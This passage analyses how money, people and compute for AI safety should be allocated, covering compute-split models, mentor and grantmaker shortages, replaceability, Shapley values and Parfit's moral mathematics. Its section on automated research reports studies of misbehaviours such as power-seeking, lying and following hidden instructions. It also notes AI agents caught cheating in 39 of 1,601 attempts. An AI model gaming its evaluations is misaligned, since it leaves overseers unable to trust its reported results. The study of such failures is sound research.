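AI companies also have to divide their *compute*, the chips and computing time for training and running models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one company and assumes that it starts by using 50% of its compute to make models more capable, 5% to make them safer and 45% to serve customers. The model covers a dangerous period of 18 months, which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at everything. In the model, a regulator wants to lower the risk during that period without taking too much from customers or delaying progress by more than a year.

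The risk in each month comes from two sources. Some of it builds up with the time spent at a given level of capability, and some comes with each step to a higher level. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both:

> risk per month = (risk from time at this level + risk per step × speed) × e^(−S)

Half of the learning about safety happens without any dedicated compute, for example by watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety research. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

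In the main case, the regulator may reduce the services customers receive over the period by 11.5%. If the company spreads the extra safety work evenly over that time, safety gets 14.8% of compute, customers get 35.2%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% without intervention to 58%. This is a reduction of about 15% per doubling of the safety share, again more than the usual 5% to 10%.

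If the company does the safety work early instead, the probability falls to 51% with the same loss to customers. Safety work starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share returns to 5% by the midpoint in capability. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the risk still to come. Diverting compute at that stage also takes less from customers, because the company has less compute and weaker models. If the probability starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

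Gan calls this a conditional scenario and says the figures are not estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the same example, the group judged that requiring companies to show their systems are safe would reduce the figure to 40%. Gan treats this requirement as a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause has that effect. The fall to 51% follows largely from this choice.

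The baseline also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, perhaps because the final AI can help make its successors safe. In a variant where the danger continues, a constant allocation with the same limit on lost services leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe.

Whether customers should give up compute for extra safety work is less settled than when the company should use it. In Gan's baseline, they should, as long as they can use the compute that becomes free once capability research has finished. But if capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute, some of the compute for extra safety work should come from that research instead. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That includes free users and internal work, so the share that went to research could be above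 or below 64%.

In this model, the regulator can impose the split on the one company, and the limit on delay represents its rivals. Gan has companion papers on competing companies and on agreements between countries. He also cites Fudenberg and Koh, who study how fast to go in a race when systems must pass a fixed safety threshold. Competition could change what a company is willing to do, but a model of competition still requires a figure for how much risk each unit of safety research removes.

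### From the total budget to the next dollar

The optimal budget for AI safety can be large because each dollar does a little good and returns diminish very slowly. It can also be much smaller because the first few billion dollars produce most of the benefit. An optimal budget of 16% of GDP therefore doesn't prove that almost any gift to AI safety is worth making.

The table compares Jones's baseline curve with a reduction of 5% per doubling, assuming a 10% probability of catastrophe and $5 billion of worldwide safety spending so far. Both columns use his value of life, include the cost of all ten years of spending and assume US GDP is $29 trillion. The last row assumes the catastrophe would kill eight billion people.

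| | Jones's curve | 5% per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Best budget (% of GDP per year) | 16 | 5 |
| Cost of the next basis point | $83 billion | $68 million |
| Cost per expected life saved | $104,000 | $85 |

The next dollar is about 1,200 times less effective under the curve with the larger budget than under the other. If a malaria charity can save a life for $5,000, a donor who believes the larger-budget curve should give to the charity, and one who believes the other should give to AI safety. Both donors would still agree that society should spend trillions of dollars on safety over the next decade.

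Even the right curve would describe a programme in which a planner sends each dollar to the best use still available. But a donor with $100,000 has to choose among the groups asking for money this year, and the group it funds may have nobody senior enough to supervise the researcher it hires.

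## Whether money, people or compute is scarce

A response curve treats safety effort as a single quantity, so a year of a beginner's work counts the same as a year of her supervisor's. But research needs people to do it, someone experienced to direct it, computing power, and money. If one of these runs short, adding more of the others may help very little.

### Binding constraints

Suppose the field has 100 mentors and 600 junior researchers. Each mentor can supervise four juniors, and a junior without a mentor produces nothing useful. Then:

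> supervised researchers = the smaller of (juniors) and (4 × mentors)

Suppose a field has 100 mentors and 600 juniors, and each mentor can supervise four juniors. 200 juniors then have no supervision. Mentors are the *binding constraint*, the input whose shortage limits output. A donor who funds one more mentor adds four supervised researchers, while funding one more junior adds none. The field's average of 0.57 supervised researchers per person (400 divided by 700) is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of adding either a mentor or a junior.

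The constraint can also change. Once the field has 150 mentors, all 600 juniors have supervision, and the next mentor adds nothing until more juniors arrive.

If inputs can partly replace one another, adding more of any one of them still increases output. For example, output might depend on the square root of mentors times juniors, scaled so that the same 700 people still do 400 researchers' worth of work. The next junior then adds a third of a researcher's work, and the next mentor adds two researchers' work. This could happen if a mentor with five juniors gives each of them less time, or if juniors learn partly from one another. The next mentor still adds six times as much as the next junior, but a donor who pays for another junior no longer wastes the money.

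### Junior researchers and their supervisors

The main evidence that mentors are scarce comes from MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship. In late 2025, its employee John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. They said that many able juniors were entering the field but that organisations had too few senior people to supervise them, even when they had the money to hire. A senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of juniors before the quality of the work drops, which seems closer to the square-root version than the strict one.

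Organisations therefore look for people who need almost no supervision. They also need to avoid hiring mistakes, so a recommendation from a researcher they trust counts for more than credentials, interviews or publications. A few large organisations had room for more staff, but their own headcount rules stopped them from hiring.

Teichman did all the interviews and the analysis himself, and he reports impressions, not counts, so it is unclear how many of the 23 described each problem. Few of the interviews were about governance. MATS also had an interest in the answer, because it trains researchers and was asking for donations when it published the results. But employers said they couldn't absorb junior researchers, who make up most of the people fellowships produce. That finding goes against MATS's interest, so it is more believable than the recommendations for better training that follow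 it.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the April 2026 review of hiring needs, reaches the same conclusion, but it relies heavily on Teichman's interviews and other material from MATS, so it is not independent confirmation. Its author had also been in the field for only four months, and she warns readers about both limitations. She also reports her own unpublished research, which found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that many also leave places empty.

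The review also identifies research managers as especially hard to find. A good research manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher, so a larger group of people could take on some of a mentor's work. In the strict version of the example, a manager who let one mentor supervise six juniors instead of four would add two supervised researchers.

### Vacancies with hundreds of applicants

Far fewer programmes train people for roles outside research. In spring 2026, the organisers of a new fellowship for generalists (people who run programmes, organisations and events) counted about seven such fellowships, with around 300 graduates expected that year. The 2,000 to 2,500 graduates forecast for research fellowships would come from around 20 programmes.

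They had an obvious reason to emphasise the gap, and the count alone doesn't show a shortage. They estimate that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety and a few thousand do research, so training places are split in roughly the same proportion as jobs. Their experience of hiring is better evidence of a shortage. They report that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five meet the basic requirements. The April review describes the same pattern, also from anecdotes.

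A job can stay unfilled despite hundreds of applications because the employer needs several qualities in one person. Suppose 300 people apply to be head of operations. One in ten has run operations at a growing organisation, one in ten knows AI safety well, and one in five would accept the location and salary. If these qualities are independent, the expected number of suitable applicants is 0.6, and there is a 55% chance that nobody is suitable. With twice as many applicants, that chance would still be 30%.

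In reality, the qualities tend not to go together. According to the April review, employers mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who don't share the organisation's mission. Finance and legal jobs are easier to fill because they require less knowledge of the field. If a job didn't require that knowledge, six of the same 300 applicants would be suitable.

An empty operations post can slow research too. The review suggests that hiring a good head of operations might allow an organisation to take on several more researchers. In that case, the lack of a head of operations is the binding constraint, and the marginal impact of the person hired includes some of the extra researchers' work.

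Employers may be causing some of the shortage themselves. One reader of the review objected that environmental, labour and religious movements have employed organisers for decades, and suggested that AI safety groups were looking in the wrong places. If outsiders could learn enough about AI safety in a few months, hiring them would be quicker than waiting for fellowships to train more insiders. According to the review, leaders of organisations often get no more reward than researchers, despite taking on more risk and responsibility. Where the missing reward is salary, a lack of money to pay leaders is part of the reason they are scarce.

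### Money and the people who give it away

Funders also have trouble hiring. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated in 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He made the estimate quickly and had little confidence in it. If it is right, the $1.85 billion forecast for 2026 comes to between $31 million and $62 million per grantmaker. The same number of people would have handled between $10 million and $19 million each in 2025.

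In a May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving said it expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. It said that if it hired one person fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that other major funders have the same problem and calls for dozens of new grantmakers.

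Recruiters have an incentive to say that a job is important, so Coefficient Giving's actions are better evidence than its statements. It closed an open call for proposals partly to free up staff, and extended its application deadline because too few people had applied. Even so, the $30 million overstates a new grantmaker's impact. If the money would otherwise be spent a year later, the grantmaker's impact is the value of spending it a year sooner, plus any improvement in the choice of grants.

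The writer Scott Alexander questioned whether the shortage was real. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could use an extra $10 million well. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in temporary evaluators, sometimes including him, who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He couldn't see why Coefficient Giving needed so many more staff if these evaluators' grants do good.

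The post's author replied that good organisations can have funding gaps because they want money from other donors, because Coefficient Giving hasn't had time to assess them, or because they could do some good with more money but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar. The last reason weakens the claim that grantmakers are a strict constraint, since Coefficient Giving could spend more without hiring anyone if it accepted less valuable grants. Grantmakers and money can therefore partly substitute for each other, as in the square-root version.

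The author also expected most of the new staff time to go into planning and creating projects. Creating a project means finding a gap and recruiting a founder to fill it, which takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications but may be necessary. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants when Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy, wrote at the time that a lack of grantmakers had held back its giving. But when his team looked for grants they were missing, they were surprised to find few excellent ones ready to fund. If that is still true, a new grantmaker who only reads proposals will add little.

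Coefficient Giving does hire some generalists straight from university. According to the post, it can take on only as many as its experienced managers can handle, so a shortage of mentors limits hiring here too.

Some researchers, however, are short of money. In *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, a fundraising appeal, the Long-Term Future Fund argued that early-career researchers outside the big AI companies still needed grants, and that $1 million would pay for about ten person-years of research and career changes. The fund has since closed, and the April review says there are whole categories of project that Coefficient Giving doesn't fund.

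The field can be "talent-constrained" and "funding-constrained" at the same time. An organisation may have a large grant but no head of operations, while an independent researcher has a mentor but no salary. A gift of $100,000 could pay the researcher for a year, but it would probably do nothing for the organisation. Anyone estimating the value of a dollar or a worker therefore has to specify where in the field they would go.

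### Compute and access to models

Computing power is often scarce outside the AI companies too. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs (AI chips) at a time. About 85% had no budget for renting more through the cloud. A US government pilot programme of shared AI resources has supported about 900 research teams and educators in all fields. For safety research, the non-profit Center for AI Safety offers free use of 256 GPUs (CAIS, *Compute Cluster*).

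Compute limits a project only if more of it would improve the research. In an older survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more respondents named talent than compute as important to a project's success. But they weren't specifically safety researchers, and the cost of training the largest models has since risen steeply. The need for compute also depends on the project. Four GPUs are enough for a lot of work on the internals of a small model, but not for training a frontier model.

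For people who test the newest models, access can matter more than chips. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get only days with a model before its release, where they once had weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with a cap on usage, and large security tests are becoming too expensive to run. A donor could pay for the larger tests, but only the company that owns an unreleased model can give testers another week with it, however much money or staff they have.

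*Model access for third parties* argues that giving outside groups the same models that AI companies' staff use might do more good than increasing those groups' headcount tenfold. The argument depends on public models lagging three to six months behind the best internal ones, and on AI speeding up research more and more. The companies' advantage from better models could then grow from a factor of two to a factor of sixty. This is a forecast, and the less AI speeds up safety research, the less access would help.

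Inside the companies, managers decide how much compute safety researchers get. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool", for which demand has historically exceeded supply. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling very capable AI, a commitment so large that an outside donor could hardly have bought it.

### Research by AI agents

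If AI can do some of the research, the shortage of people may ease or move to different roles. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to test whether AI can do this. Chen and Kirchner worked at Anthropic, which sells the model.

The agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time, in small open models. The ten were caving in to a user's false belief, obeying disguised harmful requests, following instructions hidden in data, seeking power, lying under pressure, inventing facts, stereotyping, leaking private information, gaming a measure of success and hiding uncertainty. Each had three to five scored tests.

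Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, spent about half an hour training a model with each method, looked at the scores and tried again. They couldn't see the test questions or copy good behaviour from a stronger model. Their best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never worked on, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

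For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

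The contest favoured the agents, though, because the researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents typically tried around 150 methods. The best of 150 noisy scores will also tend to be too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

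The study's best-known figures also exaggerate the difference because they compare the agents' best methods with an average of human ideas. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers 20%, but the 20% is an average over six people's ideas. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea, which would put that idea between 60% and 70%.

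Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so expert direction may not be scarce at all on problems like these, which is bad news for senior researchers as well as juniors. But people had already turned each problem into something an agent could score, by choosing the tests and checking by hand that each one measured the right behaviour.

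*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) had predicted much of this a few months earlier. It argues that AI is making research easy to carry out, and that the scarce skill will be turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which of them matter. Africa concludes that funders should stop paying for extra people to implement ideas. Teichman's interviewees also expected less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. They said that experienced engineers notice when an AI agent has written bad code, while juniors often accept it.

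Checking results could become the next constraint. If a team can properly check ten findings a month and its agents produce fifty, more agents add nothing. Chen and colleagues used other AI agents for much of the checking, and caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Checking is harder for tasks where no test can settle whether an answer is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research includes many such tasks, and that people and agents could miss the same errors and wrongly conclude that a model was safe.

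A method that scores well in an experiment may not help much outside it either. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an earlier study of how a weak model can train a stronger one, agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two models for about $18,000. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on one of its production models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

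Automation also uses more compute. At half an hour each, 150 attempts take 75 hours of training on a single chip, or about 19 hours on four. A university group with four of the same chips could run that many. But Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when a model has been working on a task for days, and studying these reliably could take many long runs. If each attempt took a week instead of half an hour, the same search would take about nine months on four chips.

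## Replaceable workers and shared credit

*Replaceability* is the extent to which someone else would have done the same job equally well. It determines much of the fourth factor in the impact equation, the share of a person's work that would not have happened anyway. An employer with dozens of qualified applicants for a research post will fill it even if the first choice declines, but an employer that has spent a year looking for a head of operations may not find anyone else.

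### The gap to the next candidate

On the simplest view, a hire's impact is only the difference between what she achieves and what the next candidate would have achieved. A commenter in *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a research assistant has no counterfactual impact if someone else would have done the job equally well, unless the post would otherwise have stayed empty.

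Both possibilities fit into one calculation. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the post stays empty if she declines it, and that a replacement would otherwise do 80% as much as she would. Then she adds all of her output in the first case and a fifth of it in the second:

> 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

Her counterfactual impact is 44% of what she does in the job. That share depends heavily on the post. If a runner-up who is 95% as good would certainly take the job without her, the share is 5%. If she is a head of operations whose post would have a 70% chance of staying empty without her, and any replacement would be half as good, the share is 85%.

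Few posts stay empty forever, so the 30% often represents a delay. If the employer would have filled a two-year post seven months late, she adds 43%, almost the same as before. The employer would also have kept the salary while the post was empty, so her impact is smaller by whatever that money would have bought.

### The chain of displaced candidates

When she takes the job, the person who would have taken it does something else. If he leaves AI safety, the 44% figure does not change. If he takes another safety job, he contributes something there and may displace a third person, who then does something else too.

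Suppose all these jobs are equally important, each has the same 30% chance of staying empty, and each candidate in the chain does 80% as much as the one before. Counting her own output as 100, she adds 44 in the first job. There is a 70% chance that she displaces somebody, who brings 80 to a second job and adds 44% of that, or 35. This step contributes 25 to the expected total, the next contributes 14, and so on:

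> 44 + 25 + 14 + 8 + ... = 100

The chain fully offsets the impact lost to replaceability, because it eventually reaches a post that would have stayed empty, and the field ends up with one more worker. If half of the displaced candidates leave AI safety at each step, the total is 61.

The chain adds less value when the number of posts is fixed. In the earlier example, 100 mentors could supervise only 400 of the 600 junior researchers. If a new junior takes one of those 400 places, the chain ends with somebody losing supervision, so her impact is her output minus that person's. If mentors choose well, that person is the weakest of the 400, and the difference in output may be much larger than the difference between her and the runner-up for her own post.

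She also gives up whatever she would have done instead. Suppose that was another safety job, where she would have done 60% as much. If half of the displaced candidates leave at each step there too, that job would have added 37, so choosing the first job adds only 24. If her alternative was hospital software, AI safety still gains 61, but she has to weigh that gain against the loss to patients.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

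80,000 Hours presented replaceability as one of its key ideas when it started. Its example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. She seems to save 100 lives, but another surgeon would probably have taken the job if she hadn't. The charity used the argument to support taking a well-paid job to donate, reasoning that few people give away 30% of their income, so anyone else in the job was unlikely to make the same donations. At times it also suggested that a job's direct impact is typically near zero, and used this as a partial defence of taking jobs that might do harm.

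80,000 Hours withdrew its stronger claims about replaceability in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), because an employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary, the top candidate may be much better than the next one, and the displaced candidate can work for another useful organisation. The charity apologised because it feared that the simple version of the argument had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

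These reasons rest on argument and on what employers say, and the first and third are in tension because if nobody else would take the job, nobody is displaced. The second reason depends on how well employers can rank applicants. If interview scores correlate at 0.5 with later performance, someone who scores one standard deviation above the runner-up will on average perform only half a standard deviation better. In AI safety in 2026, the first reason fits operations and senior posts far better than junior research posts.

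80,000 Hours advised people to ask a prospective employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. If they got no answer, they should look at the organisation's work, their own fit for the job and the skills they would gain.

Its change of mind on harmful jobs is easier to defend. A large harm is still large if the person's true effect is half the apparent one. An engineer who thinks that more capable AI models are dangerous, and takes a job making them anyway, can't dismiss the danger by pointing to the other applicants. If we use the numbers above and ignore the displaced candidate, 44% of the harm would not have happened without her. Under most moral theories that don't judge acts purely by their results, taking the job would be objectionable even if the figure were zero.

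### When a leading scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied how the early, unexpected deaths of 112 academic stars affected their collaborators' output. The timing of these deaths had little to do with how the research was going, so later changes in the collaborators' output are reasonable evidence of what the stars had contributed to it. The collaborators' publication rate, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

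According to MIT News, which covered an earlier version of the study, the decline appeared only several years after the death, and projects already under way did not suffer. The economists therefore ruled out the disruption of finding a new co-author as the cause. For a hypothetical star with 40 collaborators, the loss would equal the output of two or three of them, in addition to the star's own papers.

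The field as a whole may lose much less. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. Their collaborators published less in those subfields afterwards, but other scientists published 8.6% more on average. The newcomers built on different earlier research, and their articles were unusually likely to be highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the eminent scientists' leadership.

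Close colleagues can therefore find a star very hard to replace even when the field can replace the star easily or is held back by them. The 8.6% doesn't account for the work that newcomers gave up elsewhere, which might have been just as useful. Both studies are about people who already led their fields, so they are poor evidence about a junior hire. AI safety is much smaller than the life sciences and might have fewer outsiders ready to move in.

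### Why individual impacts don't add up

Counterfactual impact is a poor way to divide credit. Suppose a safety project needs both an engineer and a mathematician. Each is credited with the project's full impact, because it would have failed without them, so their impacts add up to twice the project's actual impact. If either could have done the project alone, neither has any counterfactual impact, and the sum is zero even though the project succeeded.

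*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) illustrates the second case with Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. If neither man had any impact because the other would have invented it anyway, it is hard to say where calculus came from. How much later the other man would have finished is a separate question. (Nuño Sempere also wrote the 2026 paper on funding thresholds.)

Double counting also makes results look cheaper than they are. In another of Sempere's examples, saving a life takes a charity, an evaluator that recommends it, a philosopher who makes such giving popular and a donor, and each spends $5,000. Each can truthfully report that its $5,000 saved a life, but repeating all four steps to save another would cost $20,000. The donor's figure of $5,000 is right only if the other three have already done their part or will do it anyway. In AI safety, a course, a fellowship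 and an employer can likewise all count the same new researcher.

### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divides a joint result so that the shares add up to the total. The contributors join one at a time, and each gets whatever the total rises by when he or she joins. Since the order is arbitrary, the rule averages over every possible order. For contributor *i* out of *n*, the value is:

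> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *S* is a group of other contributors, |*S*| is the number of people in it, and *v*(*S*) is what that group would achieve by itself. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly that group joins before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to the group.

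Suppose a project worth 1 needs a funder and either of two equally good researchers, A and B. Three contributors can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Who completes the project |
|---|---|
| Funder, A, B | A |
| Funder, B, A | B |
| A, funder, B | Funder |
| A, B, funder | Funder |
| B, funder, A | Funder |
| B, A, funder | Funder |

The funder completes the project in four of the six orders, and each researcher does so in one. Their Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Their counterfactual impacts are 1, 0 and 0, because the project would fail without the funder but would still succeed if one researcher left.

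With *n* equally good applicants, the employer's share is *n*/(*n* + 1), because it completes the project in every joining order except those where it joins first. With one applicant, the two split the credit evenly. With three, the employer gets 75% and each applicant gets 8.3%. Sempere gives the employer's share with seven applicants as 85.7%, but that is the share with six, and the correct figure is 87.5%.

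The rule can also handle a replacement who is slightly worse. The graduate in the opening example would find ten flaws in AI models and the second choice would find eight, so the graduate's counterfactual impact is two flaws. The Shapley values are 6.3 flaws for the employer, 2.3 for the graduate and 1.3 for the second choice. It is strange to give the second choice any credit if the purpose is to reward people for what they did, because the second choice never worked there.

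Shapley's rule is the only one under which the shares add up to the total, people who contribute equally get equal shares, someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and a person's shares in two separate projects can be added together. Sempere emphasizes that the order in which people contribute doesn't affect their shares. A donor who counts only what the last gift adds has a reason to wait until others have given, then claim credit for the whole result.

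Sempere's main argument is about cooperation. Suppose twenty people can each do a project worth 10 alone, or all join one worth 100 that fails if anybody is missing. If each expects the other nineteen to join, each calculates a counterfactual impact of 100 from joining and 10 from working alone, so they all join. Together they achieve 100, when they could have achieved 200 by working separately. The Shapley value of joining is only 5 each, so people who used it to decide would work alone. Sempere concludes that if everyone maximises Shapley value per dollar, the group gets the most for its money. He offers an informal proof of this, and describes his own enthusiasm as close to partisanship.

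### Parfit on what groups do together

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that people shouldn't choose between acts by comparing their shares of a joint result. In one of his examples, retold in Philosophy Now, four people are about to save 100 trapped miners. A fifth could join them or save ten other people on her own. If she joined, her share of the rescue would be 20 lives, but the four don't need her, so she would save nobody extra.

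In the second case, the rescue needs all four of its members, and one of them could save 50 people elsewhere instead. His share of the credit is 25 lives, but if he leaves to save the 50, the other 100 people die. Each rescuer's Shapley value is also 20 in the first case and 25 in the second, so choosing by Shapley value leads to the same two mistakes.

Parfit thought at the time that people should sometimes consider what they do together. If two men shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot makes the victim worse off. Parfit argued that each man acts wrongly because together they harm the victim.

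Parfit (1988) took this back in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*, where he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to group effects. In his revised view, the two men together act wrongly, but neither individual act makes things worse. Each man is still to blame if he believed that his shot would kill.

The draft also covers cases like that of the twenty people, which Parfit calls lower peaks. If all twenty have joined the big project, anyone who left alone would make things worse, although they would do better if they all left. He sees no reason to change what each person should aim at, because only individuals make decisions, and each should predict what the others will do. When everybody knows that one outcome is plainly the best, each can expect the others to aim for it. People who can talk to one another can more simply agree to do so.

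*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, makes a similar reply with four rescuers. Together they could save 100 people, or each could save 50 alone. If the others would give up the joint rescue when one of them leaves, leaving saves 200 people instead of 100. Joining is right only if the other three will go whatever happens. It then saves 100 people instead of 50. (The post gives 200 instead of 100 for this last case, which doesn't fit its own example.)

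This reply shows that each person can choose correctly by looking at consequences. It doesn't guarantee that the group will do well, since four people who all wrongly think the others are committed will save 100 people instead of 200. Sempere is right about that risk, but the four could avoid it by telling one another their plans, without using Shapley values.

Sempere also describes a case where sharing seems to give the better answer. Ten people each release a copy of the same AI model, and the first copy does all the damage, worth 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual harm is zero, but the Shapley value assigns each of them 1 million. Parfit's approach also implies that they shouldn't release it, without dividing the damage. Holding back can't make things worse, and it prevents all the damage if the other nine hold back too. If there is a 1% chance of that, holding back is worth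 100,000 units in expectation.

Parfit did allow shares in one situation, where the average effect of an act equals its marginal effect. In his example, many people each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men in the desert. While the cart has room, every pint does the same good, so an equal share of the total correctly measures what one pint adds. Once the cart is full, another pint overflows and adds nothing. Similarly, a thousandth of what 1,000 safety researchers have achieved is the right figure for the next researcher only if that person would add as much as the average. Because of diminishing returns, the next researcher would add less.

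Not all philosophers followed Parfit in giving up group effects. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) defends a reading of his original claim. But Frank Jackson, whose work influenced Parfit's draft, had argued that ignoring group effects is not a mistake for people who judge acts by their results.

### Which measure to use

Someone deciding whether to take a job or make a grant should use counterfactual impact, because the choice changes only its own consequences, which include how other people react. Suppose two donors can each give $1,000 to a joint project that needs $2,000 and is worth 15, or to separate projects worth 10 each. If the first has already given to the joint project, the second should complete it, because her $1,000 would add 15 there and only 10 elsewhere. If she used Shapley values, she would credit herself with only 7.5 for the joint project and wrongly choose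 the separate one.

One solution is to treat decisions that others have already made as fixed, and to share credit for the result only among those still deciding. If only one person is still deciding, her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact. If several are, they can compare the total value of each joint plan, as a single agent would. In the donors' case, the two separate projects are worth 20 together, and the joint project is worth 15.

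*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues that Shapley values should be used more widely because most of the world broadly shares the goals of effective altruism, even though it isn't allied with the movement or cooperates with it only implicitly. Funders who meet year after year adjust to one another, so a decision that looks settled this year may be open again next year. But an estimator can include those reactions directly in the counterfactual without using Shapley values, which divide credit but don't predict how another funder will respond.

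Shapley values are better suited to questions about credit, such as how to split a prize or how several organisations can report a joint success without double-counting it. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing these questions with questions about what to do. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a post on Bentham's Bulldog, attacks the philosopher Leif Wenar, who had asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for a boy saved by a bed net when his mother chose to use it. A reader of the post pointed out that Wenar was asking about credit, while Parfit's argument is about what to do.

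Even for credit, the shares depend on how the estimator counts the contributors. In the example with two researchers, if the funder's board and its grantmaker both have to approve the project and are counted separately, each gets 5/12. Each researcher's share then falls from 1/6 to 1/12, although the project is the same. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity sends vaccination reminders in an Indian state. The charity's cost per vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20 when he counts the government as ten agencies instead of one.

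The calculation also needs a guess at what every possible group of contributors would have achieved without the rest, and 20 contributors can form more than a million groups. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) describes a theorem showing that no method of dividing credit has all the properties people would want, so anyone who uses such a method has to decide which properties to give up.

The choice between the measures matters less when each person has only a small chance of making the difference. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a result that would by itself prevent a catastrophe. The group's chance of success is about 1%. Each researcher's counterfactual impact is 0.990 in 100,000 and their Shapley value is 0.995 in 100,000, so the two agree to within 1%.

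If each researcher had a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding instead, somebody would almost certainly succeed. Each researcher's Shapley value would be about 1 in 1,000, and their counterfactual impact about 1 in 2.3 million. The more confident someone is that the field will succeed anyway, the less they should expect one more researcher to add, however large that researcher's share of the credit.

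## Results that others would have reached later

Even if a field is certain to find a result, it may find it too late. Most results would eventually have been found by someone else, and critics conclude that most researchers have little counterfactual impact. In a 2024 forum post, *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that in science generally, a discoverer probably changed little if someone else would have made the discovery soon afterwards. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, the sociologist Robert Merton went further and held that even a discovery with only one discoverer had rivals, who stopped because someone else published first. On that view, a researcher contributes only a *speed-up*, the time by which a result arrives earlier than it otherwise would have.

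### What a speed-up is worth

A speed-up has value if people need the result during the time gained:

> value of a speed-up = chance that people need the result during the time gained × effect of having it

Suppose a team finds a way to detect deception by AI models six months before anyone else would have. If a dangerous system arrives during those six months, having the method lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. There is a 10% chance that it arrives then, so finding the method early lowers the overall probability by 0.1 percentage points. It makes no difference if the system arrives before the team has the method, or after others would have found it anyway.

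Ten basis points is the value of the whole finding, but one researcher usually contributes only part of a finding. Cotton-Barratt calculates that one more unit of effort brings a solution forward by 1/*R* years, where *R* is the field's total effort in the year it succeeds. If 3,000 people are working on the problem that year, an extra researcher-year brings the solution forward by about three hours. If the dangerous system has a 20% chance of arriving each year, those three hours are worth 0.007 basis points. Solving the problem sooner also frees other people's time, but he thinks this rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of two.

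His model covers findings that people keep using, such as a malaria vaccine, where getting the result a year earlier adds a year of benefits. He makes an exception for results that are useful only once, such as breaking a cipher to read a single message. Much of AI safety is closer to this exception, because having a safeguard two years before the dangerous system arrives is no more useful than having it just in time, unless other work builds on it.

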